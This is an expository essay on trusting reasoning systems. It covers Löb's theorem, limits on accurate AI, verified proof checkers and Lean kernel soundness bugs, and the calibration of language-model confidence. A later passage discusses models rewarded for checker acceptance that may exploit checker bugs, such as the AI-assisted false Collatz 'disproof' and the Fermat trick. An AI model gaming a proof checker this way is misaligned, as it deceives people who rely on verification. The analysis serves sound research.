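Turing found that for any true statement of the form "every whole number has property P," where a computer can check P one number at a time, some system in the series just beyond all the numbered ones proves it. But there are many ways to describe a level that high, and Turing chose a description that is legitimate only if the statement is true. Confirming that the description is legitimate is as hard as establishing the statement, so climbing the series does not remove the need to find a proof.

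Whoever uses such a series has to take its top level on trust, which may be reasonable. Someone who understands the axioms of Peano arithmetic and thinks they are true has a good reason to accept T₁, since sound rules applied to true axioms give only truths. But that reason doesn't come from a proof in T₀. People who verify proof checkers face the same limit.

If the machine at the dam reasons in T₁₀, it can approve a successor that relies on T₉, which can approve one that relies on T₈. After ten replacements, a machine that uses T₀, the bottom of the series, controls the dam. Each machine has a weaker proof system than the one it replaced, even though people usually replace a machine to get a better one.

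### Giving up a principle

Ahrenbach studies the problem in logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. If □A means "the agent knows A", the three facts in Löb's proof become familiar assumptions about the agent. She knows the theorems of her logic. If she knows A and knows that A implies B, she knows B. If she knows A, she knows that she knows it, which is called positive introspection.

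Most logics of knowledge assume that whatever a reasoner knows is true (□A → A for every A). If she can also think about sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then A", Löb's proof applies and she knows everything, including that 0 = 1. A popular logic of belief fails in a similar way. It assumes that she never believes a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then implies that she does believe one.

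Ahrenbach proposes two logics, Reasonable and Supported, that avoid the problem. He wants to keep sentences that refer to themselves because people can understand them, he treats the first two assumptions in Löb's proof as standard, and he is unwilling to say that people can know falsehoods. A logic of knowledge that keeps all of this has to give up positive introspection. That seems acceptable in a theory of people, who may know that the museum closes on Mondays without having any view about whether they know it. Giving up positive introspection doesn't help the machine at the dam, because for ordinary proofs the corresponding fact is a theorem about S, not an assumption that a designer can drop.

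Weaver instead adds a term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. His system includes the principle that if A holds then A is assertible, but not the converse, that assertible statements are true. For statements that use the term, it also drops the law that every statement is either true or not true. In exchange, it proves that all its own theorems are assertible. From "A or □A" it can conclude that A is assertible, and if every condition on an infinite list is provable, it can conclude that the whole list is assertible.

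The machine could then open the bridge if its designers let it act whenever "the bridge is safe" is assertible. Weaver proves that if the system he started from is sound, his system never labels a false statement of arithmetic assertible. So the designers still have to trust the original system and decide that "assertible" is good enough to act on.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

Löb's theorem is about systems that prove things. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same kind of self-reference for AI systems in general. They define three properties:

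- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A must determine whether programs halt. A always finishes and gives the same output for the same input. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "this program halts", the program runs forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

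If A answered "halts", it would be wrong, so an accurate A never gives that answer. The program therefore halts. A person who trusts A can work this out in a few lines, but A has to abstain. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever.

Suppose someone asks Jane, "Will you answer no to this question?" Jane can't answer correctly, because if she says no, the right answer was yes, and if she says yes, the right answer was no. A friend who is certain that Jane never says anything false can predict that she will keep quiet, so the friend knows that the right answer is no. The friend can know this without being cleverer than Jane, as long as she trusts Jane and is a different person.

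The theorem works the same way. A second machine that assumed A was accurate could solve A's problem, and a person would fail on a question built around her own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that people reason better than machines. They distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older argument that Gödel's theorem shows people can see truths no machine can. A common reply to that argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

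Engineers could build an improved A that gives the right answer about this program, but a new program built around the improved version would then pose the same problem. The problem also arises when the question is whether a program halts within a billion steps. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program for which an accurate system can't settle this question in much less than a billion steps, although a person who trusts the system has a short proof that the program doesn't halt in that time. They also extend the result to other properties, such as whether a program ever does something harmful.

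### When a system can say "I don't know"

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) begins with a much easier problem. A patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each of which delivers the drug at its own rate, and she wants the shortest total treatment time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split between the treatments is correct.

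The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rates. Bastounis and colleagues follow Turing in allowing a number to be described by a program that prints better and better approximations to it. For example, "one half" and a program that prints 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 and so on describe the same number. An AI reasons consistently if, whenever it correctly answers one description of a problem, it also correctly answers all the others.

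They prove that an AI that always answers will be wrong on infinitely many descriptions of such problems, however much time and memory it has. The proof again builds the AI into the question. The second rate is 1/2, and the first is a program that prints 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 while it runs a copy of the AI on this very question. If the copy recommends only the second treatment, the program makes its later digits slightly larger, so the first treatment is faster. If the copy recommends anything else, the program makes them slightly smaller, so only the second treatment is right. Someone with the AI's code can write down such a question in the programming language MATLAB, using at most about 3,300 characters more than the AI itself.

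Paradoxically, a more limited AI can avoid the trap if it has to accept only one description of each problem. In the collections that Bastounis and colleagues construct, only one problem has equal rates, so a designer can store an answer for its single description. For every other problem, the AI computes digits of the rates until it can tell which is larger.

An AI that accepts every description can still be trustworthy, meaning that it is never wrong, if it can say "I don't know". It compares the two rates until their digits show which is larger, then gives the answer with a proof. If it reaches its time limit first, it says "I don't know". It can solve any problem in which the rates differ, given a long enough limit. When the rates are equal, it always says "I don't know", because no finite number of matching digits proves that two numbers are the same.

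Bastounis and colleagues derive a general condition from this. The AI will eventually answer some questions, given enough time, and will always give up on the others. If the AI is trustworthy, there must be a procedure that eventually confirms every question in the first group as belonging to it, and never confirms one that doesn't belong. Logicians call such a group Σ₁. The second group need not have such a procedure, and in Jen's case it doesn't. Her AI cannot tell in advance which questions it will never answer, so it has to try and then give up, and its "I don't know" may mean only that it needed more time.

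The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the AI also needs a method that correctly answers the questions in the first group. An AI that always says "I don't know" meets the definition of trustworthiness but is not useful.

### Does a small error rate help?

Both results require correct answers to every question, a much higher standard than people apply to doctors or weather forecasters. A system known to be wrong on 1 in 1,000 of the questions people ordinarily ask isn't accurate by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

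A person who knows only A's error rate can no longer prove that the program built around A halts, because A may be wrong about this program. She can't even be 99.9% sure, because that figure comes from ordinary questions and this one was designed to defeat A. A can't answer it correctly either. If A always finishes and always gives the same answer, the program does the opposite of whatever A predicts, so A must either give no prediction or be wrong. But anyone who runs A and sees its answer can then say correctly what the program will do.

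A system that answers at random can technically do better, because Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning requires only some chance of solving each problem. A coin flip has some chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, so the definition is no longer very informative once errors are allowed.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a theorem about a weaker kind of accuracy. They treat the probability that a system answers "halts" as its confidence, and require this to be within 25 percentage points of the program's true chance of halting. They then build a program that runs the system on itself many times. If the system answers "halts" more than half the time, the program almost always runs forever. If it does so less than half the time but not never, the program almost always halts. All of these frequencies, as well as exactly half, are too far from the program's true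 chance of halting. A system that meets the requirement therefore never answers "halts" for this program, although the program halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain, but under their definition it could still answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

This requirement is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to each program separately. A system could be well calibrated over thousands of programs and still be badly wrong about one of them.

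Bastounis and colleagues likewise prove that there are infinitely many errors, which doesn't mean that errors are common. There are infinitely many multiples of a billion, for example, but only one in every billion whole numbers is one. They also write that an AI that reasons consistently cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. The theorem behind this claim is that no checker that makes random choices can have a better than even chance of judging correctly on every question. If one could, it could be turned into a checker that is always right by working through its possible random choices until one verdict accounted for more than half the probability, and they prove that no checker is always right. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that correctly judges 99.9% of the questions in a random sample.

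A small error rate of that kind is possible, and for most purposes it is enough. It has to be measured by testing the system against answers that someone else knows, as with the rules learned from the clinic's records, and it applies only to questions like those in the test. It gives no protection against a hostile questioner who has the system's code and can choose to ask only trick questions.

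## Milawa, HOL Light and Lean: proof checkers that are themselves checked

Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to test the proof on a random sample of questions. Mathematicians use them for theorems that are hard to referee, and engineers use them to verify chips and software. But proof assistants are large programs, and a bug in one could let it accept a false theorem. John Harrison asked "Who checks the checker?" in his 2006 paper *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*.

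### What a kernel does

The usual way to make a proof checker trustworthy is to keep the code that has to be correct small. In HOL Light, only a kernel of about 400 lines can create theorems. The rest of the program can look for proofs by any method, but the kernel has to carry out each inference. A bug outside the kernel can therefore stop HOL Light from finding a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem. Some other proof assistants write out the whole proof for a separate, much simpler program to check, which gives similar protection.

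A theorem in HOL Light consists of a set of assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them, with the sign ⊢ between the two. The kernel has ten rules for making theorems. One of them is

from Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u, infer Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u,

where Γ and Δ are sets of assumptions and Γ ∪ Δ combines them. Suppose the kernel has already made these two theorems:

- {x = 3} ⊢ x + 1 = 3 + 1
- ⊢ 3 + 1 = 4

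The kernel compares the right-hand side of the upper equation with the left-hand side of the lower one. Both are "3 + 1", so it makes the theorem {x = 3} ⊢ x + 1 = 4, keeping the assumption. If the lower theorem were ⊢ 1 + 3 = 4, the kernel would report an error, because this rule compares expressions and does no arithmetic. Someone would first have to prove ⊢ 3 + 1 = 1 + 3 and then apply the rule twice.

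A proof checker applies an inference rule by running code, so the rule needs no extra premise to justify it. This avoids the regress in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which the tortoise keeps asking for such a premise. Anyone who wants to trust a theorem has to inspect the kernel, the axioms, and the theorem's statement with the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

Most of the ten rules are as simple as this one, but substitution is harder. Harrison's example is a function that takes a truth value called x, ignores it, and returns something that is also called x but has a different, unspecified type. Substituting truth values for that type would make the two x's the same variable, and the function would return its input instead of ignoring it. The kernel has to detect the clash and rename one of them. Harrison reports that almost all the implementation bugs in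 HOL Light and its relatives involved renaming variables.

### Proving a rule once

Proofs built from small steps can be very long. For example, a proof that reverses the order of a sum with 1,000 terms by swapping one pair of neighbouring terms at a time needs 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 swaps, and the kernel has to check them all. An engineer could instead add a rule that two sums with the same terms are equal, which a program can apply by comparing two lists. But a mistake in the new rule would make the whole system unsound.

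Reflection is a way to add such a rule safely. The engineer describes the new rule inside the logic and proves, using only the old rules, that any theorem the new rule yields could also be derived with the old ones. The system then uses the new rule without writing out the swaps. Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed extending proof checkers this way in 1979.

Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof compares two sets of rules and does not establish that what the old rules prove is true. However, when the new rule yields A, the system has established only that a proof of A exists, and it then treats A as proved. This is Weaver's easy remedy of acting on □A as well as on A. The designer has to build in that step, which is safe if the logic is sound.

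### Milawa

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built around reflection. Its kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp, and at first it accepts only the most basic steps. When Milawa starts up, it replaces this checker with a series of more powerful ones, called levels 2 to 11. Level 2 adds rules of propositional logic, level 3 adds rules about basic functions, level 10 can rewrite expressions when certain conditions hold, and level 11 accepts whole proof strategies as single steps. Before each replacement, the current checker must accept a proof that the next one is sound.

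According to the Milawa website, the finished theorem prover discovers the soundness proofs for all the levels and writes them in a form that the original checker can check, which is why Davis calls it self-verifying. This isn't circular, because the finished prover only has to find the proofs. If a bug made it produce a bad one, the original checker would reject it.

One step at a higher level can replace several lower-level steps, but the higher levels prove nothing that the kernel couldn't prove with enough time. In this they differ from the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each system can prove theorems that the previous one can't.

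All ten levels depend on the kernel, however, and nothing in the series checks that. ACL2's *Milawa*, a page in the manual of a related theorem prover, notes that Davis's dissertation discussed the kernel informally and at some level simply assumed that it was correct. Magnus Myreen later filled this gap with another proof assistant, HOL4. He and Davis report proofs that

- Milawa's logic is sound,
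- the kernel's source code follows that logic, and
- the software that runs the kernel executes it correctly.

The last of these was the hardest, because a theorem prover written in Lisp needs a Lisp system to run it, and the source code of such systems typically takes up 15 to 50 megabytes, far more than any small kernel. Myreen and Davis therefore wrote their own, called Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Their main theorem, which combines the three results, is that Milawa's kernel proves only true statements when it runs on Jitawa, however anyone uses reflection. The HOL4 proof therefore also justifies the step from "a proof of A exists" to A.

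Anyone who relies on the theorem still has to trust that an unverified 200-line C program sets up the computer's memory correctly, that the processor behaves like its mathematical model in HOL4, and that HOL4, which has its own kernel, is sound. Moving the trust to HOL4 helps because Milawa and HOL4 are different programs with different logics, so an accidental mistake in one is unlikely to hide a mistake in the other.

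### HOL Light examines itself

Harrison had earlier used HOL Light to verify HOL Light. He wanted to show that its logic (called HOL, for higher-order logic) is sound and that its code follows the logic. By Gödel's theorem HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so he proved two statements close to it:

HOL ⊢ Con(HOL − ∞)

HOL + I ⊢ Con(HOL)

Con(X) means that X is consistent. The symbol ∞ stands for HOL's axiom of infinity, which guarantees infinitely many individuals, and I is an extra axiom about very large sets. So HOL proves that a weaker version of itself is consistent, and a stronger version proves that HOL is consistent.

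Infinity makes the difference because a consistency proof interprets every type of object in the logic as a set, so that the axioms come out true and the rules preserve truth. HOL has truth values, individuals, and functions built from these. Without the axiom of infinity, one individual is enough. There are 2 truth values, 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those functions to truth values. The numbers grow quickly, but every type stays finite, so all the types fit inside an infinite set, which full HOL has.

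With the axiom, the individuals form an infinite set, such as the whole numbers. The functions from individuals to truth values form a larger infinite set, the functions from those to truth values form a larger one still, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any single set is big enough for all of them, but Axiom I states that one exists. Harrison points out that standard set theory proves such a set exists, so most mathematicians have already accepted it.

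Harrison defends both results on the grounds that they cover the mistakes people actually make, although a sceptic could object that one is about a weaker logic than HOL's and the other assumes more than it proves. A bug in renaming variables leads to a contradiction whether or not the logic has an axiom of infinity, so a proof about the version without that axiom would expose it. Harrison's defence seems right, because many programmers have written a faulty substitution, while few people worry that HOL's axioms are inconsistent.

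HOL Light might also have a bug that made it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else would appear in this proof. A better answer, which he also gives, is that HOL Light can record its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check independently, since that program uses a similar logic but has very different code.

Harrison verified a model of his code, not the code itself. For example, the real program sometimes interrupts a calculation and restarts it with a new variable name, which he had to express differently in the logic. He also left out the rules for introducing definitions, which was a larger omission because a bad definition can make a sound logic inconsistent. If Milawa accepted the definition f(x) = 1 + f(x), it could prove f(0) = 1 + f(0), but it can also prove that nothing equals itself plus one. Milawa therefore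 requires a proof that every new function terminates. Early versions of HOL accepted some bad definitions.

### Candle and Lean4Lean

*HOL with Definitions*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, extended Harrison's proof to cover definitions and produced a verified version of the kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. *Candle* (2025) describes the complete clone of HOL Light that resulted from this line of work. The main theorem about the clone is that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic, and the proof extends down to the machine code. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* presents the clone to users as HOL Light running on CakeML.

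In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, Abrahamsson and Myreen added a function for fast calculation to Candle's kernel and extended the soundness proof to cover it. This serves the same purpose as reflection, but people proved the new function safe outside Candle before adding it, whereas Milawa checks such proofs itself as it starts up.

Candle has the verification that Harrison's project lacked, but the same limit applies to both. A soundness proof for all of HOL has to assume something that HOL can't prove. Candle's theorem also assumes that the hardware works.

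Many of the proofs that AI systems now write are in Lean, a different proof assistant for which verification has made less progress. In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second type checker, written in Lean itself. It was the first complete alternative to the original, which is written in C++. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Because Lean can be used to prove properties of programs written in Lean, Carneiro also began proving that the checker follows Lean's logic, but he reported only initial steps.

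### Bugs in Lean, and who finds them

On 22 July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A hostile program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, who had worked on the verified HOL Light kernel, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace N with 3N + 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the disproof was wrong, but both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. The article also mentions soundness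 bugs found in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post, quotes the developers' account of what happened. The fault was in how the kernel handled definitions, as in early HOL. When a user defines a new type of data with certain nested parts, the kernel makes simplified copies of those parts and checks the copies. If the data never used some parameter, the parameter dropped out of the copy, and the kernel never checked it. A meaningless expression hidden there was enough to prove a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's long proof to a short one and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

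Nanoda did check the hidden parameter. But it had an unrelated bug, which its author had fixed only a week before Gopinathan's report, and Kumar's proof hid an expression that old versions of nanoda would accept. He believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean because Carneiro had copied that part of Lean's design, and a second checker protects against the first one's mistakes only where it was designed independently.

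More fixes followed on 10 August. The release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.33.0 list twelve changes under kernel soundness. Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Another fixes a possible soundness bug, and the other six make the kernel more robust. Two of the five bugs could also defeat comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, unless the user ran an external checker as well.

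In September, the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the output as true. For one text operation, the compiled code disagreed with the logical definition. Given a position far beyond the end of a text, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

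The kernel was not at fault, and a careful reader could have spotted the trick from the axioms the proof used. Lean can list these for any theorem, and for this one it listed three standard axioms and a fourth that stood for trust in the compiler. A tick beside a Lean proof is not enough reason to accept it without checking this list.

These bugs produced false theorems only because someone set out to produce them. A user would not have met the Collatz bug by accident, because the part of Lean that people normally write in catches the bad expression before it reaches the kernel. This fits the "robust view" described in Harrison's 2006 slides, according to which theorem provers have bugs, but these seldom make a theorem that someone cares about look proved when it isn't, and people are more likely to go wrong in specifying what they want to prove. There had already been at least one exception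 by then, when someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem and the proof turned out to depend on a bug.

The robust view assumes that whoever writes a proof is trying to find a correct one. A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its output doesn't necessarily have that aim. If exploiting a bug is easier than finding a valid proof, the model may find the bug after enough searching, without any intention to deceive. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Collatz case, but the proof there relied on a different bug in each of two programs, which would be very improbable if errors occurred at random.

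Lean's developers also test checkers with proofs that should fail. One such proof, *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a false rule for calculating with whole numbers. A correct checker derives the rule itself and compares the result with the rule in the file. A faulty checker may instead compare the rule in the file with itself, so it finds a match and accepts a contradiction.

### When a model writes the proof

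With a good kernel, we don't need to know how reliable who or what wrote a proof is. Davis and Myreen argue that bugs in a fast, complicated proof-search program don't matter much if a simple program checks its results. A language model could likewise be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be useful, as long as the kernel rejects the 99 bad proofs.

A proof checker can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic has announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody is likely to read it all, but the theorem fits on one line. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can instead check that the Lean statement means this, look at the list of axioms, and run more than one checker.

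On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says that OpenAI plans to add more. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain issues. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and revised fourteen others.

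For the other 58% or so, readers need some idea of how often the model is wrong. The withdrawals don't provide one, because they reveal only the errors that people found in a day. Reading the papers is also slow. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read one on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. Other models can judge proofs in ordinary language, but their verdicts don't carry a kernel's guarantee.

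A Lean proof would have ruled out the sign error, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. But according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the fourteen revisions also dealt with problems in statements, hypotheses and citations. If a theorem is stated with the wrong hypothesis, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

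Even a very simple theorem can be proved correctly and still fail to express what its author meant. Milawa's logic has no negative numbers, and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a bank wants to prove that its customers can never overdraw their accounts, and an engineer writes the requirement as "balance − withdrawal is at least 0". Milawa can prove this for every balance and withdrawal, because even 3 − 5 is 0. But the bank's software may still let a customer with £3 take out £5. Verifying Milawa's kernel would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the requirement and the proof is correct.

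One safeguard is to take the theorem statement from someone who did not write the proof. An October 2025 discussion in the archive of the Lean community (2025) concerns a paper with thousands of lines of Lean, nearly all written by ChatGPT. Its human authors argued that readers need not fear that the model had proved the wrong theorem, because the statement came from an existing public collection of formal conjectures. That is much better than letting the model write both the statement and the proof, though the statement in the collection could also contain a mistake. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of results, the company says its staff helped formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. Outsiders who don't want to rely on the company's assurance have to read the formal statements themselves.

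How hard it is to check that a formal statement means what it should depends on the subject. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties. Only specialists can check a formal version of that claim, because they have to understand a long series of definitions, each of which depends on others.

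## Language models that state their own confidence

Lean's kernel contains every rule a Lean proof depends on, so a reader can look them up, but language models have no such list. A model learns from an enormous amount of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and its habits of inference are somewhere in those numbers. Nobody wrote the habits down, so nobody can assign each one a certainty factor, as MYCIN's builders did with their rules.

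People can still ask the model how confident it is in each answer, then check over many answers how often it is right at each level of confidence. If about 90% of the mathematical claims it made with 90% confidence turned out to be correct, its stated confidence would help someone reading one of OpenAI's manuscripts that has no Lean version, even if nobody could explain how the model had reached its claims.

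### Calibration error

The usual measure of this match is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

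where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It claims 60% confidence in the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but both gaps increase the calibration error.

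A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning has a calibration error of about zero, even though the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones, so researchers usually report a second number. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all. The model in the example scores about 0.56. Relabelling its two confidence levels as 75% and 65% would reduce its calibration error to zero but leave its AUROC unchanged. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call these two properties metacognitive calibration and metacognitive sensitivity.

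In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had a model give an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates improved when they first showed the model several of its own attempts.

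The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

### What later training did

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then train it further to be useful, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so this later training favours confidence even where the model is unsure. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and noticeably less so after the later training.

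Models that reason at length before answering usually go through another kind of training, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this training on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The share of right answers rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the same kind of question, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other sets of questions.

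The fall in calibration error on HotpotQA is less of an improvement than it looks. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims complete certainty has a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which are exactly the trained model's scores. On the other questions, the trained model was right 53.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.46 and again an AUROC of 0.50. The training seems to have produced a model that says it is certain of nearly everything and whose calibration error depends only on its accuracy.

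Larger and newer models have not obviously solved this. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 end each attempt at a problem with a confidence rating. On olympiad-style proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings distinguished good proofs from bad ones at close to chance level, scoring 0.55 on a measure equivalent to AUROC. This score does not measure calibration, and the ratings were more informative in some of the other tests. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found that confidence largely follows how hard a question is for models in general. This suggests that a model can be fairly well calibrated by recognising hard questions, without any information about its own particular weaknesses.

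Liu and colleagues describe the research as divided. Some studies find behaviour that resembles human self-monitoring, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful confidence judgments.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. (His birthday is in the autumn, and the model offered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.)

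Kalai and colleagues trace language models' false statements partly to pretraining. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model could avoid stating falsehoods by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of the way developers grade models.

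Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first answers "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting a quarter of them right. The first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model will pick the one that made 30 false statements.

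A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p)k,

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In the example, the honest model still scores 60, while the guesser scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

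Kalai and colleagues want the widely used tests to adopt this kind of scoring and to state the threshold in the instructions. They doubt that adding a few tests for false statements would be enough while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing. They seem right about the incentives, but a penalty only helps a model that can tell which of its guesses are likely to be right. A model that is 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will keep answering and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

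### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold tells the examiner only whether the model's confidence was above or below t. Damani and colleagues changed the training reward so that the exact number matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions.

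To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence q and the true probability p, so the best q is p. With p = 0.7, a model that states 70% confidence scores 0.49 on average, compared with 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

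The formula also discourages a model from choosing an absurd answer and declaring zero confidence in it, even though that would be perfectly calibrated. When a model honestly states its probability p of being right, its average reward is p², so the absurd answer receives 0 and the answer most likely to be right receives the most. The logarithmic score lacks this property. It also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the squared term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated confidence would receive about −0.19 on average, less than the absurd answer's 0.

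This proof is about which behaviour the reward favours, and training might not produce that behaviour. Damani and colleagues tested seven set-ups, and the table shows four of them. In one, the model rewarded only for right answers still answers the questions, but a second model, trained separately to predict whether those answers are right, supplies the confidence.

| Version | HotpotQA: right answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other tests: right answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
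|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model giving the confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

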